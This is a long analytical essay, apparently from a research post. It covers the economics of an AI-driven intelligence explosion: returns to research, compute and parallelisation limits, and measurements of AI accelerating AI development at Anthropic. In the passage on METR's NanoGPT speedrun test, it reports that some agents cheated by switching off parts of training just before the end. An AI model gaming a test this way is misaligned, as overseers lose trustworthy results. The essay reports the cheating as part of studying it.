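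In their report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson adjusted the 2024 estimates upward for two effects those estimates left out. First, improvements in training multiply with improvements from fine-tuning, software tools and running models faster, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Second, better software gives models new abilities, which measures of efficiency mostly miss, and Eth and Davidson thought this might plausibly double r again. Their best guess was an r of about 1 to 4. They considered this unsurprising because Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI.

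They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the measured progress happened while researchers' supply of chips was growing, which it would not do in a software explosion. Nobody has measured any of these three adjustments. Each is a reasonable guess, but together they change r by more than the difference between the estimates for chess and language models.

The range of 0.5 to 2 includes very different futures. Suppose that AI takes over all research when efficiency is doubling every month, and ignore duplicated work. At r = 0.5, efficiency would be about 13 times higher after a year, and progress would be slowing. At r = 2, efficiency in the mathematical model would become infinite in less than three and a half months.

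Eth and Davidson also expect r to fall as software approaches its physical limits, but they see no reason to think those limits lie just above the first system that can automate AI research. Training such a system will probably take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that software could become much more efficient. If r is above 1 now but falling, an explosion is more likely the sooner full automation arrives.

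### When "harder to find" is not enough

In autumn 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argued that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which they saw as a reason to think an intelligence explosion less likely.

Their conclusion about ideas concerns β. An explosion depends on r, so a positive β doesn't rule one out. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, likewise uses an exponent separate from λ for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Every estimate of r in the last table implies a positive β, including the estimate of 3.5 for solvers of logic problems.

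Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The research required rises by 19 per cent per doubling if r = 4, doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 0.5. Garicano and Imas's evidence of rising costs therefore counts against a self-sustaining acceleration only if the research required more than doubles each time efficiency doubles. Spending can also rise faster than research effort, because AI companies have been competing for the same few researchers and chips. Bloom and colleagues adjusted for this in other industries by dividing spending by wages. A positive β, which means that ideas get harder to find, makes an explosion less likely than a β of zero would, but almost everyone in the debate already accepts that β is positive.

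### Two conditions instead of one

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects to the growth model itself. The Jones equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer-science students, or of copies of a mediocre AI system, would do better AI research than Radford.

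Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, as Aghion and colleagues did for the economy. As AI progresses, gains in capability let it perform a larger share of the tasks, and gains in efficiency let a given amount of compute do more work on the tasks it can already perform. An explosion with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff requires both kinds of gain to be fast enough.

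If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit progress, however much work AI does on the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more and more of the tasks, but the same amount of machine labour has to cover all of them. Ideas then get harder to find for this fixed AI workforce, just as they do for a fixed human one.

The efficiency condition is the familiar one that r must be above 1, with r calculated from the compute needed to run models. The capability condition depends on tasks that only people can do, which put a ceiling on research. In Tadepalli's main case, halving the share of these tasks raises the ceiling about sixfold. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and it must also be above 1. In this model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion can still happen if the share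 left to people shrinks quickly enough.

Tadepalli estimates how quickly the share of work that people still do shrinks, using METR's time horizon. The horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that it doubled every 131 days from 2023. Tadepalli combines this with the lengths of tasks in METR's test suite and calculates that AI takes over about 60 per cent of the remaining work each time the horizon doubles. Growing training compute also lengthens the horizon, so Tadepalli attributes only 46 per cent of its growth to software.

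The central estimate is 3.45 for the capability return (95 per cent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the efficiency return (0.45 to 2.52). Both intervals include 1.

The high capability estimate depends on a figure for how research work is spread over long tasks, which comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli includes tasks of more than one hour, the capability return falls to about 1.4. It falls by about the same amount if extra work on one task can't make up at all for a shortage of work on another. With both changes, it would be about 0.5. Still, efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, so a low efficiency return is more likely to prevent an explosion.

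### What the 49 per cent means

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each time drawing the six inputs at random from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations. Only the capability condition held in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in the remaining 7 per cent.

Tadepalli explicitly rejects reading this as a 49 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion. The percentage depends on the ranges, which researchers chose by judgement. Any such simulation also gives a result near 50 per cent when its central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, whether the uncertainty around it is large or small. In this case, the median of the lower return was 0.99.

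The efficiency estimate depends heavily on these choices, and none of the three weightings below is obviously wrong. Tadepalli takes a weighted average of the first four figures for algorithmic progress in the table above, with half the weight on the one for running costs and a sixth on each of the others. With equal weights, the central efficiency return would be 0.92 instead of 1.07, and about 42 per cent of draws would meet the efficiency condition instead of 56 per cent. If Tadepalli left out the very low figure for gains that don't depend on scale, the central value would be about 1.26 and nearly 70 per cent of draws would meet the condition.

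The model also has omissions that could make an explosion seem more or less likely than it is. It leaves out compute for experiments, which could be scarce enough to prevent an explosion. But it also can't represent fully automated research, and it counts judgement better than that of the best human researchers only as higher efficiency, so it might miss an explosion caused by either. The data come from years when people did most of the research. The figure for staff growth begins in late 2022, while the one for running costs covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

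The result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that feedback is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration. Tadepalli's conditions describe where the process would eventually lead as AI took over more tasks, so an r above 1 doesn't mean that an explosion has started.

Tadepalli concludes that a government that wanted to slow AI progress could give priority to slowing gains in efficiency, because the estimated efficiency return is close to 1. In the model, a cap that lowered this return by about 6 per cent would rule out an explosion, however fast capability improved. But the 6 per cent figure depends on the central estimate. If the true return were 2, which is within the interval, the cap would have to halve it, and if it were 0.8, no cap would be needed.

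### Experiments that could narrow the range

In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, and knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of how quickly models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance would therefore help most, along with evidence of how that rate responds to research effort. AI companies have much of the relevant data, and Cunningham and colleagues list measurements that the companies could publish.

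Ho and Whitfill doubt that more statistics on past progress will settle the matter, and propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each group improves the algorithms. This would test how strongly progress depends on compute, which is hard to learn from historical data because the companies that hired the most researchers also bought the most chips. Another would test whether algorithmic gains found in small training runs hold up in larger ones.

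Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better training data. Researchers could separate the contributions of data and algorithms by training models on old and new data with the same algorithm, and on the same data with old and new algorithms. If most of the gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software explosion less likely. They wouldn't rule it out, because AI systems can filter data, write new problems and check the answers.

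Only a few companies could afford these experiments, because testing whether an improvement works at the scale of the largest models requires training a model of that size. Experiments also can't show that the growth equation will still hold when research effort grows by several orders of magnitude within a few years. Economists developed the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year.

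## Limits from compute, data and parallel work

Even if r is above 1, research may run short of something that better software can't supply. Premise 3 is that no such shortage stops the process. The most obvious candidate is compute for experiments, since a software explosion would, by assumption, run on a fixed stock of chips.

### How far labour can replace compute

Two inputs are complements if more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with lorries and drivers. They are substitutes if one can largely replace the other, as with gas and electric heating. Research labour is a substitute for compute if researchers can make up for fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. The two are complements if every promising idea needs its own large test, however clever the researchers are.

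The elasticity of substitution, which described tasks in the work of Aghion and colleagues, can describe labour and compute as well. Economists write it as σ (sigma). With L for research labour, from people and AI together, and E for experimental compute, a standard formula for research effort is:

R = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The two halves give the inputs equal weight. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = √(E × L).

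Suppose automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 while experimental compute stays the same. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 1,000), to just under twice its starting level. The table gives the result for other values of σ. The last column shows how much faster algorithms would improve at first if λ, the exponent for duplicated work, were 0.6.

| σ | Effort, with 1,000 times the labour | Effort, with a million times the labour | Initial pace, with 1,000 times the labour |
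|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 0.8 | 8-fold | 14-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | 1,000-fold | 8-fold |
| 2 | 270-fold | 250,000-fold | 29-fold |

When σ is below 1, effort again has a ceiling. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 times the original effort at σ = 0.5 and 16 times at σ = 0.8. A smaller weight on compute raises the ceiling. For example, at σ = 0.5, reducing the weight from one half to one tenth raises it from 2 to 10 times the original effort.

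In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu put this formula into the growth equation and work out when AI that can replace human researchers leads to an explosion on fixed chips. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, which means ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. But a fixed human staff would then also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

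### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by using much more compute per employee, and σ measures the size of that response. If wages double relative to the price of compute and compute per employee quadruples, σ is 2.

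When they measured compute in the ordinary way, they estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). With that σ and equal weights on labour and compute, a thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort about 330-fold.

In another version of the estimate, researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. These experiments became more expensive because the largest models grew faster than chip prices fell. This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

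Neither result is secure. The ordinary version uses better data, but accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed its answer, which shouldn't have happened if it were correct. Its σ also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but only the lower value implies a ceiling.

The version with large experiments has a worse problem. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how a company divided its compute, which said that OpenAI used a third as much for research as for training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data. They warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development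 compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which is reasonable given that there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The dispute is about whether useful experiments must get larger as models do. In the Forethought report, Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an experiment at a given level of capability. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, each could run experiments of that size. This helps if experiments at that level stay informative, but not if researchers have to test ideas at the scale of the latest model. Better algorithms make that model more capable without changing how many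 runs of that size the available chips can handle.

Eth and Davidson also expect AI researchers to learn more from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Whitfill and Wu account for this kind of extrapolation and show that it affects the condition for an explosion only if it keeps improving. If AI researchers learned to extrapolate from a ten-thousandth of the compute instead of a thousandth, they could run ten times as many useful experiments, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 20. They might also catch bugs before a run starts, stop uninformative runs early, or work more on prompts and software tools, which need little compute. All of this is plausible, but nobody has measured how much compute it would save.

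### Algorithms that need large training runs

A fixed stock of chips could also limit progress because some algorithms are much better than their predecessors only in large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations of recent years on small language models. Their study is the source of the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress that Tadepalli collects. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. All the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer, together gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for innovations they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold, whereas an earlier analysis had put the gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

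Most of the missing progress seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, the earlier type of language model, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they demanded better performance. If the trend continues, the advantage would be 352-fold at the training compute of 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data gave developers another 3.7-fold gain, and this rule also matters more in large runs. With the smaller innovations, the total gain is 3,360-fold, about half the figure in an earlier version of the study. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in doublings.

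Some apparent algorithmic progress may come from old inventions becoming more useful as companies buy more chips. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same modern design every year with ever more compute. Its algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. This kind of progress would stop on a fixed stock of chips, so an r estimated from past progress would overstate the r that applies in a software explosion.

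The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, so the 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent far less time learning to scale LSTMs than Transformers, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. The study ends in 2023 and doesn't cover models trained to reason at length before they answer.

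Cunningham and colleagues consider the usual formula, in which capability depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, conclusively wrong. They offer an extreme alternative in which capability is training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Under this alternative, better algorithms help only until efficiency catches up with compute, so progress then stops if the stock of chips is fixed.

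But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because compute was growing. Researchers who expect next year's training run to be several times larger have little reason to look for methods that work best at this year's size. If they expected no more chips, they might look for different algorithms and find them. I. J. Good's loop would then start more slowly, but it would not be blocked.

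This reply is reasonable but has little evidence behind it. Many academic researchers had only small budgets during the years Gundlach and colleagues studied, and progress at small scale was still slow. However, much of the field's effort and money went into large models, and no one has yet assigned a very large research workforce to small ones.

### Training time and data

Large training runs take months, and a new generation of automated researchers can't start work until its training ends. Eth and Davidson reply that developers choose how long to train. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a company could make its next run a third as long and still use the remaining tenfold gain for a better model. If the first run took two months and every generation shortened the next run in this way, all the runs together would take no more than three months.

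This arithmetic can't continue indefinitely. Many of the computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so adding chips increases the number of runs that can happen at once more than it shortens each run. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but they accept that r might not stay above 1 if every run has to get shorter, since efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to make models more capable.

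Data is harder to classify. Eth and Davidson count methods of obtaining good data as software, so on their account automated researchers would improve the data along with the rest of the software. This works best where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the text used in the first phase of training is probably a one-time gain, but that companies could keep producing more data for the later phases, partly with AI. They cite one analyst who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If so, the returns to automated research depend largely on how much of the data AI systems can produce themselves. Records of how people, markets or living cells respond to something new still have to come from outside the data centre, and collecting them takes at least as long as the responses do.

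### A very large research team

Automation could give a company millions of AI researchers, but the company may not have millions of useful things for them to do at once. The growth equation already accounts for duplicated work through λ, but under that equation, doubling the workforce speeds up progress by the same percentage whether the company has a hundred researchers or a billion.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that adding research effort can't speed up progress without limit. No number of engineers could double a factory's productivity within ten minutes, because some steps have to follow others. He proposes that the tools and methods for dividing up and coordinating work limit how much research effort is useful at any one time. Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is an example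 of such a tool.

The ceiling can rise, because researchers can improve these tools too. If it rises at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual growth model still holds. If it rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than the workforce, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it rises only at an ordinary exponential rate, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate. Trammell has no estimate of which case applies to AI research. He expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share every log. But copies of one model share its biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

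In October 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam reviewed experiments with teams of AI agents. He concludes that adding agents helps a great deal with solving many problems quickly, but that the gains shrink very fast when the aim is to solve harder problems. If output grew as the square root of the number of agents (an exponent of 0.5), doubling output would take four times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.1, it would take 1,024 times as many. Naam thinks the clearest results from larger teams are worse than either case. Output appears to grow logarithmically, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same amount, or even more slowly.

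Logarithmic returns would rule out a self-sustaining acceleration from adding agents alone. Suppose the number of agents doubles whenever efficiency doubles, and research effort grows with the logarithm of that number. Between the tenth and twentieth doublings of efficiency, research effort would only double, while ideas would become 32 times as hard to find at β = 0.5. Growth would fade for any positive β.

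Models that predict an explosion assume much higher returns. Naam points out that in Eth and Davidson's illustration, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers (a λ of 1), and that Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast (a λ of about 1.4).

Naam's evidence is better at showing that those assumptions are unproven than at showing what a billion agents could do. He compares the experiments with the models at a hundred agents, then extrapolates the curves ten-million-fold to a billion. He admits that he has less data than he would like and that the returns may change. If an experiment measures the score on a fixed test, the curve also has to flatten as the score approaches 100 per cent, even if the agents could have gone on to harder problems. Adding copies of today's model is also only one part of the feedback loop.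 Successive generations become more capable, and Naam's curves don't measure that.

Agents may also be getting better at working together. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging each other and rewards them for reaching goals together. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. As Naam says, we can't tell from the number of agents in a run how much each one contributed. Nobody has reported how far a thousand agents, or a hundred with more time, would have got. Trammell suggests giving ever larger teams the same research problem for the same period, which would directly measure how much the extra agents add.

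### Picking the low apples

Running more copies may fail for a simpler reason, which is that some improvements are beyond the ability of every copy. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots in an orchard. The robots are cheap and fast, but they can't reach the apples at the top of the tree. If agents can reach a share h of all the possible improvements, then:

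share of apples left = h × e^(−p−a) + (1 − h) × e^(−p)

Here p is the amount of searching by people and a is the amount by agents, each adjusted for speed. People pick from the whole tree, so p appears in both terms. However large a becomes, it removes only the first term.

As an illustration, take a tree with 100 apples, of which agents can reach 30. Each $1,000 spent on agents finds half of the reachable apples still on the tree, and each $1,000 spent on people finds 5 per cent of all the apples still there. Starting from a full tree, agents and people working separately would pick:

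| Spending | Agents alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 15 | 5 |
| $3,000 | 26 | 14 |
| $7,000 | 30 | 30 |
| $20,000 | 30 | 64 |

Cunningham and Shetty estimated that in March 2026 agents could improve a well-optimised algorithm by as much as a professional would in about a week (about a month in another passage). Running the agent twice doesn't double the improvement, though. At $7,000 the agents appear to do as well as people, but spending another $7,000 on agents yields almost no further improvement.

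Each new model brings a burst of progress by finding improvements that the last one couldn't, and then people have to take over again. If new models arrive often, progress may look smooth. The process becomes self-sustaining only if each generation, without human help, improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it. That depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current model's abilities at each stage. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well on prompts and software tools, where testing an idea takes little compute, and worse on the main phase of training, where it takes a lot of compute to find out whether an idea works at scale.

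METR has tested something close to this model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each 1 per cent gain in speed takes people about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

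METR then gave AI agents up to $10,000 each for running costs and experiments. The agents started from an already fast record set in March 2026. METR calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each model, the budget at which people and agents would achieve the same improvement. In the orchard above, that would be $7,000. In METR's test, it ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent, and Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 per cent. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but most were adjustments to existing settings. Some agents cheated, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before it ended.

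The agents' returns levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, as the apple-picking model predicts. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that using more compute to run AI researchers currently adds little to the feedback loop. But the cost of human labour is a rough estimate, and the agents worked alone, whereas AI companies usually have people directing them. METR also hadn't tested the stronger models already released when The Decoder published its report. The better models in the test reached higher, and an acceleration depends on how quickly that reach grows, which a single test with a few models can't show.

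### Ceilings and delays

Training time and how far today's agents can get seem more likely to delay an acceleration in AI research than to limit it, because better AI can shorten training runs and get further. Coordination may also only delay it, if coordination tools improve quickly enough. Compute is the most likely limit. If large experiments and research labour are complements, or if good algorithms need ever larger training runs, software improvements alone can't sustain an acceleration. Data could similarly limit abilities that depend on information from the outside world.

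Algorithms can still improve a great deal when research effort has a ceiling. Suppose σ is 0.8, so that research effort can rise at most 16-fold, and that it reaches that limit quickly. With λ at 0.6, algorithms would at first improve about five times as fast as before, so a year's progress would take about ten weeks. With β at 0.5, progress would then slow down, returning to its old pace after efficiency had risen about 28-fold. While it lasted, this faster progress could come close to an intelligence explosion in the looser sense that Chan and colleagues use, although the acceleration wouldn't sustain itself. At σ = 0.5 the effect would be hard to notice, since progress would return to its old pace after efficiency had slightly more than doubled.

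The limit that compute sets also rises as companies add chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If that continues, AI research could keep advancing rapidly even if labour can't replace experiments at all. But its speed would depend on how fast companies could obtain chips, including those they buy with revenue from AI's other abilities.

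## How strong the feedback is in AI companies today

AI already helps to build AI, so the feedback loop in premise 1 exists. Whether it can sustain an acceleration depends on its strength, which two studies tried to measure in the autumn of 2026. In September, Cunningham and colleagues put public data into a growth model and concluded that the loop was still too weak to sustain one. In November, after eleven weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both findings can be right, because a loop too weak to sustain an acceleration can still speed up progress a great deal while a company keeps adding staff and chips.

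### Three links

The loop has three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give each link an elasticity and multiply the three together. An acceleration sustains itself if:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

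The strength of the loop is the product of three factors. One is r, the returns to research. The other two replace the simplifying assumption that doubling efficiency doubles research effort, and their product is the exponent m in the growth model. The strength of the loop is therefore r times m, which is above 1 when r is above 1/m.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have grown about threefold a year. They set the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, the slope of a line fitted to models' ECI scores against the natural logarithm of their training compute. Each doubling of compute therefore adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same.

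Nobody has measured the remaining factor, the response of research effort to capability, so they work out how large it would have to be:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent (nearer 17, because the 0.15 is a logarithm). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

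At the threshold, where r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research effort as the one before. A doubling adds 4.5 ECI points, and a 17 per cent increase in research effort with each point is just enough to double that effort.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual response from the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool Claude Code, and Opus 4.8. In early 2025, nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If research effort rose fourfold over 16 points, each point raised it by about 9 per cent.

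At 9 per cent per point, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by about 48 per cent, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. For a strength of 1, each doubling of efficiency would have to double research effort, and effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points.

### How much the inputs can move the answer

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and changing r alone could reverse its conclusion. The threefold yearly gain in efficiency covers only the main phase of training. Another estimate of the gain, covering every stage of development, is tenfold a year. With research effort still growing threefold, that would raise r to 2.1 and the strength of the loop to about 1.2.

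But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI systems that write code for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their calculation because they have no data on what companies spend on inference for research. Their rule for estimating its effect is that, if a company divides its budget efficiently, a 1 per cent increase in an input raises research effort by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of spending. If inference made up 5 per cent of research spending, a 100-fold increase would raise research effort by about a quarter.

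They consider the 6.5 the best-measured of the three factors. But it comes from data on compute, and it applies to algorithms only if better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that some algorithms helped mainly in large training runs, which suggests that the two aren't interchangeable.

The fourfold gain in productivity is the least reliable input. Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also describes how much faster people do their own work, but research effort includes experiments, which still need compute. The staff who reported the gain were using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points end at Opus 4.8, so the two figures don't cover quite the same step.

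The feedback loop could also be stronger now than the average of 9 per cent, which covers more than a year, because the response is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Each of the latest few points could be worth more than 15 per cent, even though the average is 9.

### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

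In September 2026, Ramez Naam, who doubts that large teams of agents add much, claimed that the loop would have to become five to ten times stronger. Under Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, it would have to become only 1.8 times stronger. The table shows how the gap changes with the assumptions. The 55 per cent weight on labour comes from an equation by Ryan Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026).

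| Assumptions | Strength of the loop | Increase needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Research effort rose 4-fold over 16 points, r = 1 | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| The same, but r = 2.1 | 1.18 | None |
| Only labour became 4 times as productive, with a weight of 55 per cent | 0.31 | 3.2 times |
| Only labour became 2 times as productive, with a weight of 55 per cent | 0.15 | 6.5 times |
| Inference is a tenth of research spending | 0.10 to 0.20 | 5 to 10 times |

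The last row uses a second method that Cunningham and colleagues describe but don't use for their headline figure. They treat a more capable model as equivalent to a larger number of AI researchers. Older estimates of how far extra training can replace extra inference imply that one ECI point is worth about 16 to 35 per cent more inference compute. How much that adds to research effort depends on inference's share of research spending. If the share is a tenth, one ECI point adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort, and the gap is almost exactly Naam's. On this method, the loop could reach the threshold only if inference were more than half of all research spending.

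A gap of five to ten times follows from an r of 1 if AI has roughly doubled researchers' productivity and labour is only about half of what research needs, so it doesn't require an unusual view of how quickly ideas get harder to find. To get Naam's gap, someone who accepts the fourfold figure and counts it as a fourfold rise in research effort would need an r between about 0.2 and 0.35, which is as low as the estimates for the American economy as a whole. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how productive AI has made researchers.

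The second method has weaknesses too. Its value for a more capable model combines two studies of different tasks and older models. It also assumes that companies already spend the right amount on agents, which is doubtful because the share OpenAI spends on them could rise 100-fold in half a year.

### What staff say about their own productivity

Self-reported gains from AI have grown quickly. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, and Anthropic's staff reported gains of about 4-fold with Mythos Preview. In October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

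At the threshold, research effort has to double with every 4.5 ECI points. If people's estimates were accurate and applied to research as a whole, that last doubling would put the loop above the threshold, provided the October model scores less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5.

There is little reason to take the numbers literally, though, because they come from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers them very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and faster individuals don't necessarily make the company equally faster. Earlier surveys had similar problems. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question people were answering when they gave the fourfold figure and how long they spent on it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's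 February risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk. Its reasons included the sample size, Anthropic's framing of the survey, and earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Counts of code don't depend on anyone's impressions, but they measure quantity, not quality. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Writing code is only part of research, and AI-written code may be longer or worse than what people would have written.

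In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how eight times as much code would affect research output. If each line is as good and as concise as before, every model in the note implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output. For example, if research depends equally on code and on everything else, and each can partly replace the other, eight times the code with the same amount of everything else gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. The result depends heavily on the assumption about code quality. The conclusion is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it. Claude checked the mathematics, but no second person did.

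Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. But Tom's Hardware notes that all of Anthropic's figures are unaudited and that the company published them days after filing to go public. Agents also do best on tasks like this one, which have a fixed piece of code and a clear measure of success.

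### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of an AI company's research so far. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, training compute, spending on agents and internal surveys (Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). It also interviewed about 15 staff members. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

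The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two.

METR's overall judgement differs slightly from this measurement. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team.

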